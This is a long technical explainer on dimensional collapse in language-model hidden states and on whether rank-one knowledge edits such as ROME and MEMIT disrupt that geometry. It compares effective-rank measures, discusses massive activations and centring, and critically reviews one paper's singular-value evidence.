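# Dimensional collapse in language model representations, and whether parameter edits disrupt their geometry

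## What are hidden states, and what is a parameter edit?

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a fact, such as who holds an office, without retraining it. Many editing methods alter a small part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that such edits have a built-in flaw. They say the vectors a pre-trained model uses to represent text vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, a condition they call dimensional collapse. In their account, if any part of a small weight change falls in a direction with little variation, it is huge compared with the normal signal there. The distortion then spreads through the rest of the network, and the edited model loses unrelated knowledge and the ability to reason.

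In a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Ren and colleagues call their framework a "falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". Each link in the framework can fail while the others hold. A model may work well with a low-dimensional space, and an edit may rotate or distort the space without flattening it. One very large direction can also make a space look collapsed even though the model uses all the other directions. A model may also perform badly for reasons that have little to do with the geometry of its hidden states.

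### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers with the same design. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same through every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model whose geometry Ren and colleagues measured, each vector has 4,096 entries.

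Each layer then adds two vectors to the one it receives. Its attention block computes an addition from the current token and the tokens before it, and so moves information along the sentence. Its feed-forward block (many papers say "MLP") computes another from the current token's vector alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

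h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where h⁽ˡ⁾ is the token's vector after layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ the attention block's addition and m⁽ˡ⁾ the feed-forward block's. After the last layer, the model converts the vector of the last token into next-token probabilities.

The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Every block takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) takes this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

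A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer, or after one of the blocks inside it. This definition covers both h and m, so it matters which one a study measured. Ren and colleagues recorded their vectors at the down-projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward block. They therefore measured what the block adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself, and the two may differ in geometry.

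### The matrix H and its singular values

Studying the geometry of hidden states requires a large collection of them, because a single one has essentially no geometry. Ren and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from C4, a corpus of English web text, through each model and made the resulting hidden states the columns of a matrix H. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, H has 4,096 rows and 100,000 columns. They also centred the matrix by subtracting each row's average from every entry in that row, so that the cloud of points has its mean at zero.

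Singular value decomposition describes the shape of such a cloud. If hidden states had two entries instead of 4,096, each would be a point on a sheet of paper, and together they might form a slanted cigar. The decomposition finds the direction in which the cigar is longest and the direction at right angles to it. These are the principal directions. Each has a singular value, which measures how far the points spread along it. Dividing the singular value by √n, where n is the number of points, gives their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre in that direction. For example, a cigar of 100 points with a typical distance of 3 lengthwise and 0.1 crosswise has singular values of 30 and 1.

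In symbols, H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, the diagonal of Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and V gives each sample's position along each direction. The ordered list of singular values, called the singular-value spectrum, describes how long and thin the 4,096-dimensional cloud of samples is. A low-variance direction has a small singular value, and a dominant direction has one much larger than the rest. Effective rank, a common summary of the spectrum, estimates how many directions have substantial variance.

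The spectrum leaves out a lot of information about the points. Rotating the cigar-shaped cloud by thirty degrees moves nearly every point but leaves both singular values unchanged. Stretching it to ten times its length makes it look much closer to a line, even though its width stays the same. "The edit damaged the geometry" can mean either of these changes or an actual loss of width.

### The feed-forward block as a store of keys and values

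Parameter edits usually go into the feed-forward blocks, and the reason lies in a particular reading of what those blocks do. Leaving out constant terms, a block computes

m = W f(Ax)

Here x is the token's vector after a rescaling step. The matrix A maps x to a larger vector, typically with four times as many entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The function f acts on each entry separately, for instance by setting negative entries to zero, and W maps the result back to the original number of entries.

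*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) describes this as a lookup. Each row of A is a key, and multiplying it by x gives a coefficient that is large when the text matches some pattern. The corresponding column of W is that key's value. The block's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's coefficient.

To test this reading, they sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, and collected the 25 training passages with the highest coefficients for each sampled key. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. One key in the lowest layer had its highest coefficients on passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer had its highest on passages about television shows.

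The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether its top token was the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. In the lower ten layers this almost never happened. In the upper layers the rate rose to about 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. A typical input also gave non-zero coefficients to between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. So a block blends many values in its output rather than storing each fact separately, which is a reason to expect that changing one fact will disturb others.

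### The ROME update

A parameter edit is a deliberate change to a small part of a trained model's weights, usually to alter one fact. (Other kinds of knowledge editing leave the weights alone and retrieve new facts from an outside store.) The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from Meng and colleagues. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors of the subject's name. Over 1,000 facts, this cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored single hidden states from a run without noise. Restoring the prompt's last token in the final layers worked, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. They also discovered a second, earlier site at the last token of the subject's name in the middle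 layers, where restoring one hidden state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

ROME therefore edits the matrix W of one middle feed-forward block. Geva and colleagues call each row of A a key, but in ROME the key is the whole widened vector f(Ax) that enters W, and the value is the whole vector that comes out.

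Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The key k stands for the subject: the method runs the model on short random texts ending in "Space Needle", reads off f(Ax) at the name's last token and averages the results. The value v stands for the new fact. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Nothing in the weights has changed so far. The edit itself is one formula:

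W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is the covariance of keys, without centring. Meng and colleagues define it as KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already stored, and estimate it from Wikipedia text. (A constant factor in C cancels, so only its shape matters.)

The formula is the solution to a least-squares problem. The derivation assumes that training has left W as the best linear map from the old keys K to their old values M, so WKKᵀ = MKᵀ. The edited matrix W' should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while satisfying W'k = v exactly. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for that constraint, W' must satisfy W'KKᵀ = MKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from this one gives (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update W' − W = ΛkᵀC⁻¹. The constraint W'k = v then gives Λ = (v − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), which is the difference between the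 wanted output v and the present output Wk, divided by a scalar.

Λ is a column of numbers and (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a row. Their product is a matrix whose columns are all multiples of Λ, and since the rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, this one has rank one. The pattern is distinctive enough that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify which layer of a model someone has edited. A rank-one update to a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix will generally change all 4.2 million entries, even though 5,120 numbers are enough to specify it.

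By the same formula, when the edited matrix receives another key q, its output shifts by Λ times the scalar (C⁻¹k)ᵀq. The shift always points along Λ, and its size depends on how much q overlaps with C⁻¹k. The factor C⁻¹ is there to keep that overlap small by tilting the row vector away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily. It cannot make the overlap zero for every other key, so the edit also changes the output for some tokens unrelated to the Space Needle. In the edited block, the amplification argument of Ren and colleagues therefore depends on how much of Λ lies in the low-variance directions of H.

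### Other editors, and editing more than once

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to edit many facts at once. It solves a similar least-squares problem for the whole batch and spreads the change over several layers (six in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which instead trains small auxiliary networks to turn the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning on one example into a weight update. AlphaEdit, a later method related to ROME, adds a constraint meant to protect what the model already stores.

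In single editing, a researcher changes one fact, tests the result, and restores the original weights before the next edit. In sequential editing, each edit is applied to the already edited model, so after t edits the weights carry t accumulated changes. In batch editing, the method writes many facts at once. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J as one batch, and the model then gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. When they used ROME to write the facts one after another, the model gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%, from 27.0% before any edit. Because this comparison changes both the method and the schedule, MEMIT's result is not evidence of how it performs over long sequences of edits, which is how Ren and colleagues ran it.

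### Scoring an edit

Ren and colleagues use four scores, each an average over test questions. With the Space Needle moved to Paris, they work like this:

- Reliability is the share of edited prompts that get the new answer. "The Space Needle is located in the city of" should now continue with "Paris".
- Generalisation is the same share for rewordings, such as "Where would I go to see the Space Needle?"
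- Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model answers as the original did. The original answer need not be true, only unchanged.
- Portability is the share of correct answers to questions that depend on the new fact without restating it, for instance which country the Space Needle is in. It also covers aliases and reversed relations.

Locality depends heavily on which questions count as unrelated. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues found that randomly chosen facts show little damage because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects, so they tested neighbours of the edited subject. Portability is hard for a different reason. ROME stores an association in only one direction, so the reverse, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", would require a second edit.

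None of the four scores measures whether the model can still write ordinary text, so researchers often use perplexity as well. They take a passage that the model did not produce, average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each actual next token, and take the exponential. If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had assigned each token a probability of 1/4. Lower is better, and 1 is the minimum. A sharp rise after an edit is a quick warning of general breakdown, but a model can keep a normal perplexity and still get worse at arithmetic or multi-step questions.

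## What does dimensional collapse mean, and how is it measured?

The term "dimensional collapse" comes from research on image models that learn without labels. A common way to train such a model is to make two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and adjust the network until it gives both copies nearly the same output vector, or embedding. The network could do this by giving every photograph the same embedding, which *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing et al., 2021) calls complete collapse. Contrastive training methods prevent this by also pushing the embeddings of different photographs apart.

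Dimensional collapse is less drastic: the embeddings stay distinct but all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like points in a room that all lie on one sheet of paper. Jing and colleagues credit the term to *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), which connects the condition with strong correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.99. Neither looks collapsed on its own, but the variance along their diagonal is 1.99 and the variance across it is only 0.01, so the points lie almost on a line.

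Dimensional collapse can occur even in contrastive training, which pushes embeddings apart. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a contrastive model, on the ImageNet photograph collection and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-dimensional embeddings. A number of the matrix's singular values had dropped to zero, so the embeddings did not spread over the whole space.

Jing and colleagues found two causes of collapse in simplified linear networks. First, if the alterations change a feature more than it differs between photographs, training shrinks the weights for that feature. Second, collapse can happen even with mild alterations when the network has two or more weight matrices in a row, because each singular value of those matrices grows at a rate proportional to its size, and the ones that start small fall behind. The first cause does not apply to a language model, which learns by predicting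 the next token and sees no altered copies. The second might, but they derived it only for a contrastive loss.

Dimensional collapse in a language model means that its hidden states vary in far fewer directions than their space has dimensions, without all becoming the same vector. Collapse is a matter of degree, and the definition sets no threshold for "far fewer", so whether a model qualifies as collapsed depends largely on how researchers count directions.

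Four other terms sound similar:

- Anisotropy means that vectors favour some directions over others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measure it as the top direction's share of the vectors' total squared length, which can be close to 1 even if the model uses every other direction too.
- Rank collapse with depth happens among the tokens of a single text: *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proves that their vectors become more and more alike as attention layers pile up, in simplified networks without the running sum of the residual stream.
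- Neural collapse happens late in the training of a classifier, when the vectors of all examples in a class converge on the class average.
- Model collapse usually means the decline of models trained on text that earlier models generated. Papers on knowledge editing also use it for the general breakdown of an edited model, for which "post-edit failure" is a less confusing name.

### Ways to count directions

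The usual measures all start from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, or from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λₖ = σₖ²/n, which are the variances along the principal directions. Ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values, but it is of little use on real data because rounding errors alone can change it dramatically (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022, *RankMe*).

The usual replacement is effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares pₖ that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, −Σ pₖ log pₖ. If D singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each nonzero share is 1/D, the entropy is log D, and the effective rank is D. Unequal singular values give a lower number, down to 1 when only one is nonzero.

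RankMe applies the same formula to the vectors a network produces, without centring them, and adds a tiny constant to each share. Garrido and colleagues designed it to choose between image models without labelled data. They trained 110 models with five methods, and among models trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe generally classified images better. But on a dataset of car photographs, the best model from one method did not have the highest rank. They also warn against using RankMe to compare models trained with different methods, because rank is only one of the things that affect performance. By the same reasoning, a lower effective rank is not evidence that one language model is worse than another from a different family.

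Covariance effective rank uses the variances, rather than the singular values, in the entropy formula. The participation ratio also uses the variances but replaces the entropy with a ratio of sums. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count of non-zero eigenvalues, because an additional tiny eigenvalue barely changes it. The 95%-energy rank is the number of leading directions needed to reach 95% of the total variance. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, so the values in between don't affect it.

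These measures can give very different results for the same data. The table lists their values for a centred cloud with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, and for a flatter one with 10, 1.73, 0 and 0.

| Measure | Formula | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (10, 1.73, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of σₖ above 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank from singular values | exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ/Σσ | 2.2 | 1.5 |
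| Covariance effective rank | exp(−Σ qₖ log qₖ), with qₖ = λₖ/Σλ | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλ)²/Σλ² | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 95%-energy rank | smallest k with λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.95 Σλ | 1 | 1 |
| Condition number | σ₁ divided by the smallest σ | 10 | infinite |

In the first cloud, the singular values add up to 13, so their shares are 0.77, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The entropy of these shares is 0.79, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 2.2. Squaring the singular values gives variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1, which raises the top direction's share to 97%. The entropy falls to 0.16 and the covariance effective rank is 1.18. The participation ratio squares the variances again in its denominator, giving 103²/10,003, or 1.06.

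The first cloud varies in four directions, three of them equally, but a paper could describe it as having two dimensions or one without any error in the arithmetic. The participation ratio and the 95%-energy rank also fail to distinguish it from the second cloud, which has lost two directions, because both measures respond mostly to the dominant direction. Ren and colleagues' argument is about the weak directions, and the condition number is the only measure in the table that depends directly on the weakest one.

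Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, give some evidence that the version based on singular values is meaningful in practice. They studied weight matrices rather than hidden states, in language models they had trained to have low-rank weights. Cutting each matrix down to its effective rank preserved model quality, while cutting further degraded it sharply. They decided against another common measure, stable rank (Σσ²/σ₁²), because it can stay near 1 even when many directions are active, if one singular value is much larger than the rest. The first cloud in the table has a stable rank of 1.03.

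### Flat dimension and curved dimension

Every measure in the table treats a cloud of points as flat, so none accounts for curvature. A wire coiled into a spring, for example, extends in three principal directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), aims to measure this second kind of dimension. For each point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest other point and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest. If the cloud has d dimensions and is roughly flat and evenly dense at that scale, the share of points with a ratio above μ is μ⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on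 a line, but for only about one in a thousand points in ten dimensions. Plotting the negative logarithm of that share against log μ gives a straight line through the origin with slope d.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the estimators that assume local flatness. However, Chun and colleagues note that it is often highly sensitive to noise and cannot measure global dimension. A low TwoNN estimate also does not imply dimensional collapse, because a one-dimensional curve can bend through all 4,096 dimensions of a space and have substantial variance in every principal direction. The amplification argument concerns directions with little variance, so it needs evidence from the singular-value spectrum.

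### Massive activations

The gap between singular values and variances is much wider in real language models than in the four-dimensional example. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose hidden states have 1,024 entries, before any further training. Wang took about 31,000 token vectors from 256 texts and computed the measures on the unscaled vectors, then again after scaling them all to the same length.

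| Hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B | Covariance effective rank | RankMe | Top direction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 of 28, unscaled | 1.06 | 120 | 99.5% |
| Layer 14 of 28, equal lengths | 309 | 718 | 5.8% |
| Last layer, unscaled | 193 | 771 | 13.4% |
| Last layer, equal lengths | 192 | 765 | 13.1% |

By the covariance effective rank, the unscaled hidden states of layer 14 fill about one dimension out of 1,024. The model is healthy, so this low number is not a sign of damage. It is low because one direction holds 99.5% of the variance. The covariance effective rank would be 1.03 if the other 0.5% all lay in one further direction, and only 1.07 if it were spread evenly over the remaining 1,023. The measure therefore cannot be used to tell whether the model uses two directions or all of them. Wang concludes that RankMe keeps a usable range where covariance effective rank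 does not. That seems right, but RankMe is affected too, since scaling the tokens raised it sixfold.

The cause is a few extremely large values in the hidden states. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that these values can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They hardly change with the text. The paper describes them as indispensable bias terms, meaning constants that the model relies on, and found that attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them.

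Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one such token is enough to create a dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of the others. The square of the largest singular value of an uncentred matrix is the largest total that the vectors' squared projections onto any one direction can reach. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes M and the others contribute some fraction α of R, so

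σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The top direction's share of the total is therefore at least M/(M + R), even if α is zero. If the first token's vector has length 100 and the other 99 vectors each have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 99, so one direction holds at least 99% of the total whichever way the other 99 vectors point.

They also tested this by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The token's length then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' lengths, and the entropy of the spectrum remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In some other models, massive activations build up in several stages, and the low entropy disappeared completely only when they removed every stage. This is good evidence that massive activations cause the apparent compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the compression has a function, as part of a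 middle phase in which the model largely stops mixing information between tokens. Whether or not it does, the compression is normal in a working model.

Later work has narrowed down where the large values come from. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they emerge abruptly within one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward block controls whether the large values appear. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the block outputs a mixture of a few columns of its down-projection matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

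It therefore matters where a measurement is taken. Once a block has written a massive activation into the residual stream, the running sum carries it through the following layers, so Wang's measurement at layer 14 includes it. The outputs of later feed-forward blocks need not contain it. Ren and colleagues recorded their vectors at the down-projection, so a massive activation should affect their spectrum mainly at the layers whose blocks write or cancel it.

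Scaling tokens to equal length is also justified because each attention and feed-forward block rescales a token's vector before using it, so the equal-length vectors are closer to what the next block works with. The first token still points in its unusual direction, but it counts as only one of 31,000 tokens. Wang did not scale each coordinate to equal variance, because a spectrum should show differences in variance between coordinates. Scaling changed almost nothing at the last layer, which is expected because Wang took those vectors after the model's final normalisation.

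### Why centring matters

When a cloud of hidden states lies far from the origin, leaving it uncentred makes the distance from the origin to the middle of the cloud count as if it were variation. For example, 100 points centred at the origin in four dimensions, with a typical spread of 1 in every direction, have four singular values of 10 and an effective rank of 4. Moving the whole cloud 10 units along one axis doesn't change its shape, and after centring the effective rank is still 4. Without centring, the singular value along that axis becomes about 100, the others stay at 10, and the effective rank drops to 2.2.

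Centring does not remove massive activations, however, because they occur in only a few tokens, which remain far from the average. This fits Wang's numbers for unscaled layer 14, where RankMe was 120 without centring and 121 with it. When token vectors were scaled to equal length, the difference was larger, with RankMe at 718 without centring and 782 with it.

Centring can change whether a measure rises or falls. In one of Wang's fine-tuning experiments, which used fifteen times the normal learning rate, the centred version of RankMe fell in all three repetitions, while the original version rose in two of them. A study that reports a rise or fall in rank after a change to a model therefore has to state which version it used.

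### What a small sample can show

n vectors span at most n dimensions. If a researcher takes one hidden state from each of 200 prompts, the matrix H has at most 200 non-zero singular values, or 199 after centring. In a 4,096-dimensional space, at least 3,896 directions will therefore look empty regardless of the model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran a sample of this size, 200 prompts, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reported effective ranks of 57, 59 and 63 out of 4,096 dimensions at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they reported 116 to 139 out of 2,048. They treated the rest of the space as inert.

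These estimates are also weak evidence of collapse because they depend on the scale of the hidden states. "Effective rank" here means the number of singular values of the covariance matrix above 0.01, not the entropy measure. Doubling every hidden state multiplies the covariance by four, which can raise more singular values above that threshold without changing the shape of the cloud. The reported fractions also do not match the counts. Venkatesh and Kurapath give an empty share of 94.3% for the rank of 57, but their formula, (d − rank)/d, gives 98.6% with d = 4,096.

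A sample distorts the result well before it reaches its hard limit. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derived an approximate rule:

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

P is the number of inputs, and Q is the number of coordinates sampled from a larger population. Researchers can record every coordinate in a language model, so only the number of inputs biases the estimate of dimension for the model's fixed coordinate space. If the true participation ratio is 400, then 200 inputs give an estimate of about 133, and 100,000 inputs give about 398. The rule assumes vectors of similar length, so it does not hold for raw hidden states with massive activations. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out products in which the same input or coordinate appears twice.

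Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages each token's hidden state over many contexts and shows that the remaining noise adds roughly equal variance in every direction, which makes the hidden states appear to occupy more dimensions than they do. The amount of noise depends on the variance of a token's vector across contexts. This variance differed by a factor of 700 between the paper's training runs, so a comparison of those runs could easily reflect differences in noise rather than dimension. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between them, so that noise independent between the halves averages out.

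Identifying the directions is also harder than counting them. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) measured the gradients of the loss with respect to hidden states in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 400 short texts for each model, divided into two halves of 200. The top 128 directions from each half held about 99% of the total in that half, but only 5% to 7% of the total in the other. Randomly chosen sets of 128 directions would be expected to hold about 3%. The hidden states themselves may well be more stable than their gradients, but any claim that an edit falls in a model's low-variance directions still needs the same check, because it depends on which directions those are.

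Using more tokens improves the measurement, up to a point. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 samples were enough to estimate RankMe accurately on their image models. But tokens from the same text share much of their context, so Wang's 31,000 tokens from 256 texts carry less information than 31,000 independent samples would.

### Numerical precision and what to report

Rounding distorts the smallest singular values most. Language models often run in bfloat16, a compact number format in which rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. These errors scatter the points slightly in every direction, which inflates the small singular values, so a spectrum may level off even if the true values keep falling. Computing a covariance matrix makes the problem worse because it squares the singular values. A ratio of 10,000 between the largest and the smallest becomes 100 million, which is more than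 single-precision arithmetic can resolve.

In Bell's gradient data for GPT-2 Medium, the largest eigenvalue was 4.7 × 10¹⁴ times the smallest, and the smallest eigenvalues were close to the limit of numerical precision. The condition number here therefore depends as much on rounding error as on the model. This is a problem for the amplification argument, because the condition number is the measure most relevant to it.

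For a measurement to be trustworthy, researchers therefore have to state where they took the vectors, which tokens they included, whether they centred the vectors, how they normalised them, the sample size and the numerical precision. Wang reports all of these for the value of 309. The vectors came from the residual stream after layer 14, at every non-padding token of 256 texts. Wang scaled them to equal length, centred the set of about 31,000, and computed the covariance in double precision from bfloat16 hidden states. Venkatesh and Kurapath report 57 to 63 directions for Llama, but they used 200 prompts and a fixed threshold, so comparing their figures with Wang's 309 does not show that Llama's hidden states occupy fewer dimensions than Qwen's.

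## Are the hidden states of pre-trained language models collapsed?

Ren and colleagues measured the spectra of four models before editing them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B both have 8 billion parameters; the second is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning. Llama-2-13B is an older, larger Llama model. T5-3B is an older Google model in which an encoder reads the text and a decoder writes the answer. For the three Llama-type models, Ren and colleagues recorded the down-projection outputs at selected layers for the 100,000 C4 prompts. For T5-3B, they examined only the four feed-forward blocks that MEND edits, recording both the widened vector inside each block and the block's output.

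| Model and place | Entries per vector | Effective rank as a share of entries | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 5 to 25 | 4,096 | 76–80% | 4.2 × 10⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 30 | 4,096 | 50% | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 31 (last) | 4,096 | 25% | 4.3 × 10⁶ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layers 5 to 25 | 4,096 | 75–83% | 6.1 × 10⁷ to 8.5 × 10⁷ |
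| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 30 | 4,096 | 60% | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 31 (last) | 4,096 | 34% | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| Llama-2-13B, layers 5 to 35 | 5,120 | 77–83% | 4.0 × 10⁷ to 7.5 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-2-13B, layer 39 (last) | 5,120 | 28% | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| T5-3B, widened vectors | 16,384 | 5–37% | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ to 5.7 × 10¹² |
| T5-3B, block outputs | 1,024 | 3–44% | 830 to 28,000 |

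Ren and colleagues report three signs of collapse in all four models: a low effective rank, a very small smallest singular value, and a large condition number. But these signs often don't appear together. The block outputs of T5-3B have a low effective rank, only 31 out of 1,024 in one encoder layer, yet their smallest singular values are between 56 and 1,200, far from zero. In the middle layers of the Llama-type models, the condition number is very large but the effective rank is high.

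Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an effective rank of 3,099 to 3,260 out of 4,096 at layers 5 to 25, so these middle layers are not collapsed in the usual sense. Ren and colleagues describe the effective rank as "significantly smaller than the feature dimension", which is fair for the last layer but overstated for a layer whose effective rank is 79% of that dimension. Their formal definition of collapse instead requires a very uneven spectrum with a "strongly compressed low-variance tail". A model could meet that definition with a high effective rank, so the case for collapse in the middle layers depends on the smallest singular values.

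### The last layers

The word "collapsed" describes the last layers better. From layer 25 to layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effective rank falls from 3,260 to 1,023. However, the largest singular value also grows 21-fold, from 619 to 13,003, so some or all of the fall could come from one dominant direction. If the other singular values at layer 31 were spread as evenly as those at layer 25, a single direction with about a fifth of the sum of all singular values would be enough to lower the effective rank to 1,023.

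Ren and colleagues publish only the largest and smallest singular values of each layer, so readers can't tell from their tables whether one direction dominates or the vectors have lost spread in many directions. They also describe using one vector per prompt without saying which token it came from, which matters because massive activations occur at only a few tokens.

### How much depends on the formula

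The description also leaves out the formula for effective rank, and different formulas can give very different results. Suppose the k-th singular value of a cloud is proportional to 1/√k, so the hundredth direction has a tenth of the spread of the first. In 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank computed from the singular values is 3,138, or 77%, which is close to the figures for Llama's middle layers. The covariance effective rank of the same cloud is 431, or 11%.

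The cloud's condition number is only 64, so it is not close to flat in any direction. If Ren and colleagues computed effective rank from singular values, as the original definition does, Llama's middle layers may well look like this cloud, which has most of its variance in a minority of directions but is not flat. If they computed it from variances, the spectra must be much more even than in the example, because the effective rank computed from variances is never higher than the one computed from singular values.

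### Is the smallest singular value real?

Machine-learning software usually defaults to single-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with a relative spacing of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The standard algorithms for singular value decomposition make errors that scale with the largest singular value, even when they compute the smallest. In single precision, a singular value below 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest is therefore indistinguishable from zero, because the computed value is mostly rounding error.

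At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 194.1, which puts this threshold at 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The reported smallest value is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about a seventh of the threshold. The same comparison for the other layers comes out as follows:

- In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smallest value is below the threshold in five of the seven layers. At layers 15 and 31 it is about twice the threshold, which is still too close to trust.
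- In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it is below the threshold in all seven layers.
- In Llama-2-13B, it is below the threshold in all nine.
- In the block outputs of T5-3B, it is far above the threshold everywhere.

Ren and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is calculated from their published tables. Whether it undermines their values depends on the precision they used. They report using PyTorch's `torch.linalg.svd` on a GPU but do not state the number format. In double precision, the threshold would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest value, and every number in their tables would exceed it.

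A singular value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ would be hard to explain even if the decomposition had been done in double precision. Over 100,000 samples, it means that the vectors typically lie about 10⁻⁸ from the centre along that direction, compared with 0.6 along the strongest direction. If the model ran in bfloat16, rounding inside it would scatter the vectors by far more than 10⁻⁸ in every direction, so a singular value this small would be possible only if some step after the rounding had flattened that direction.

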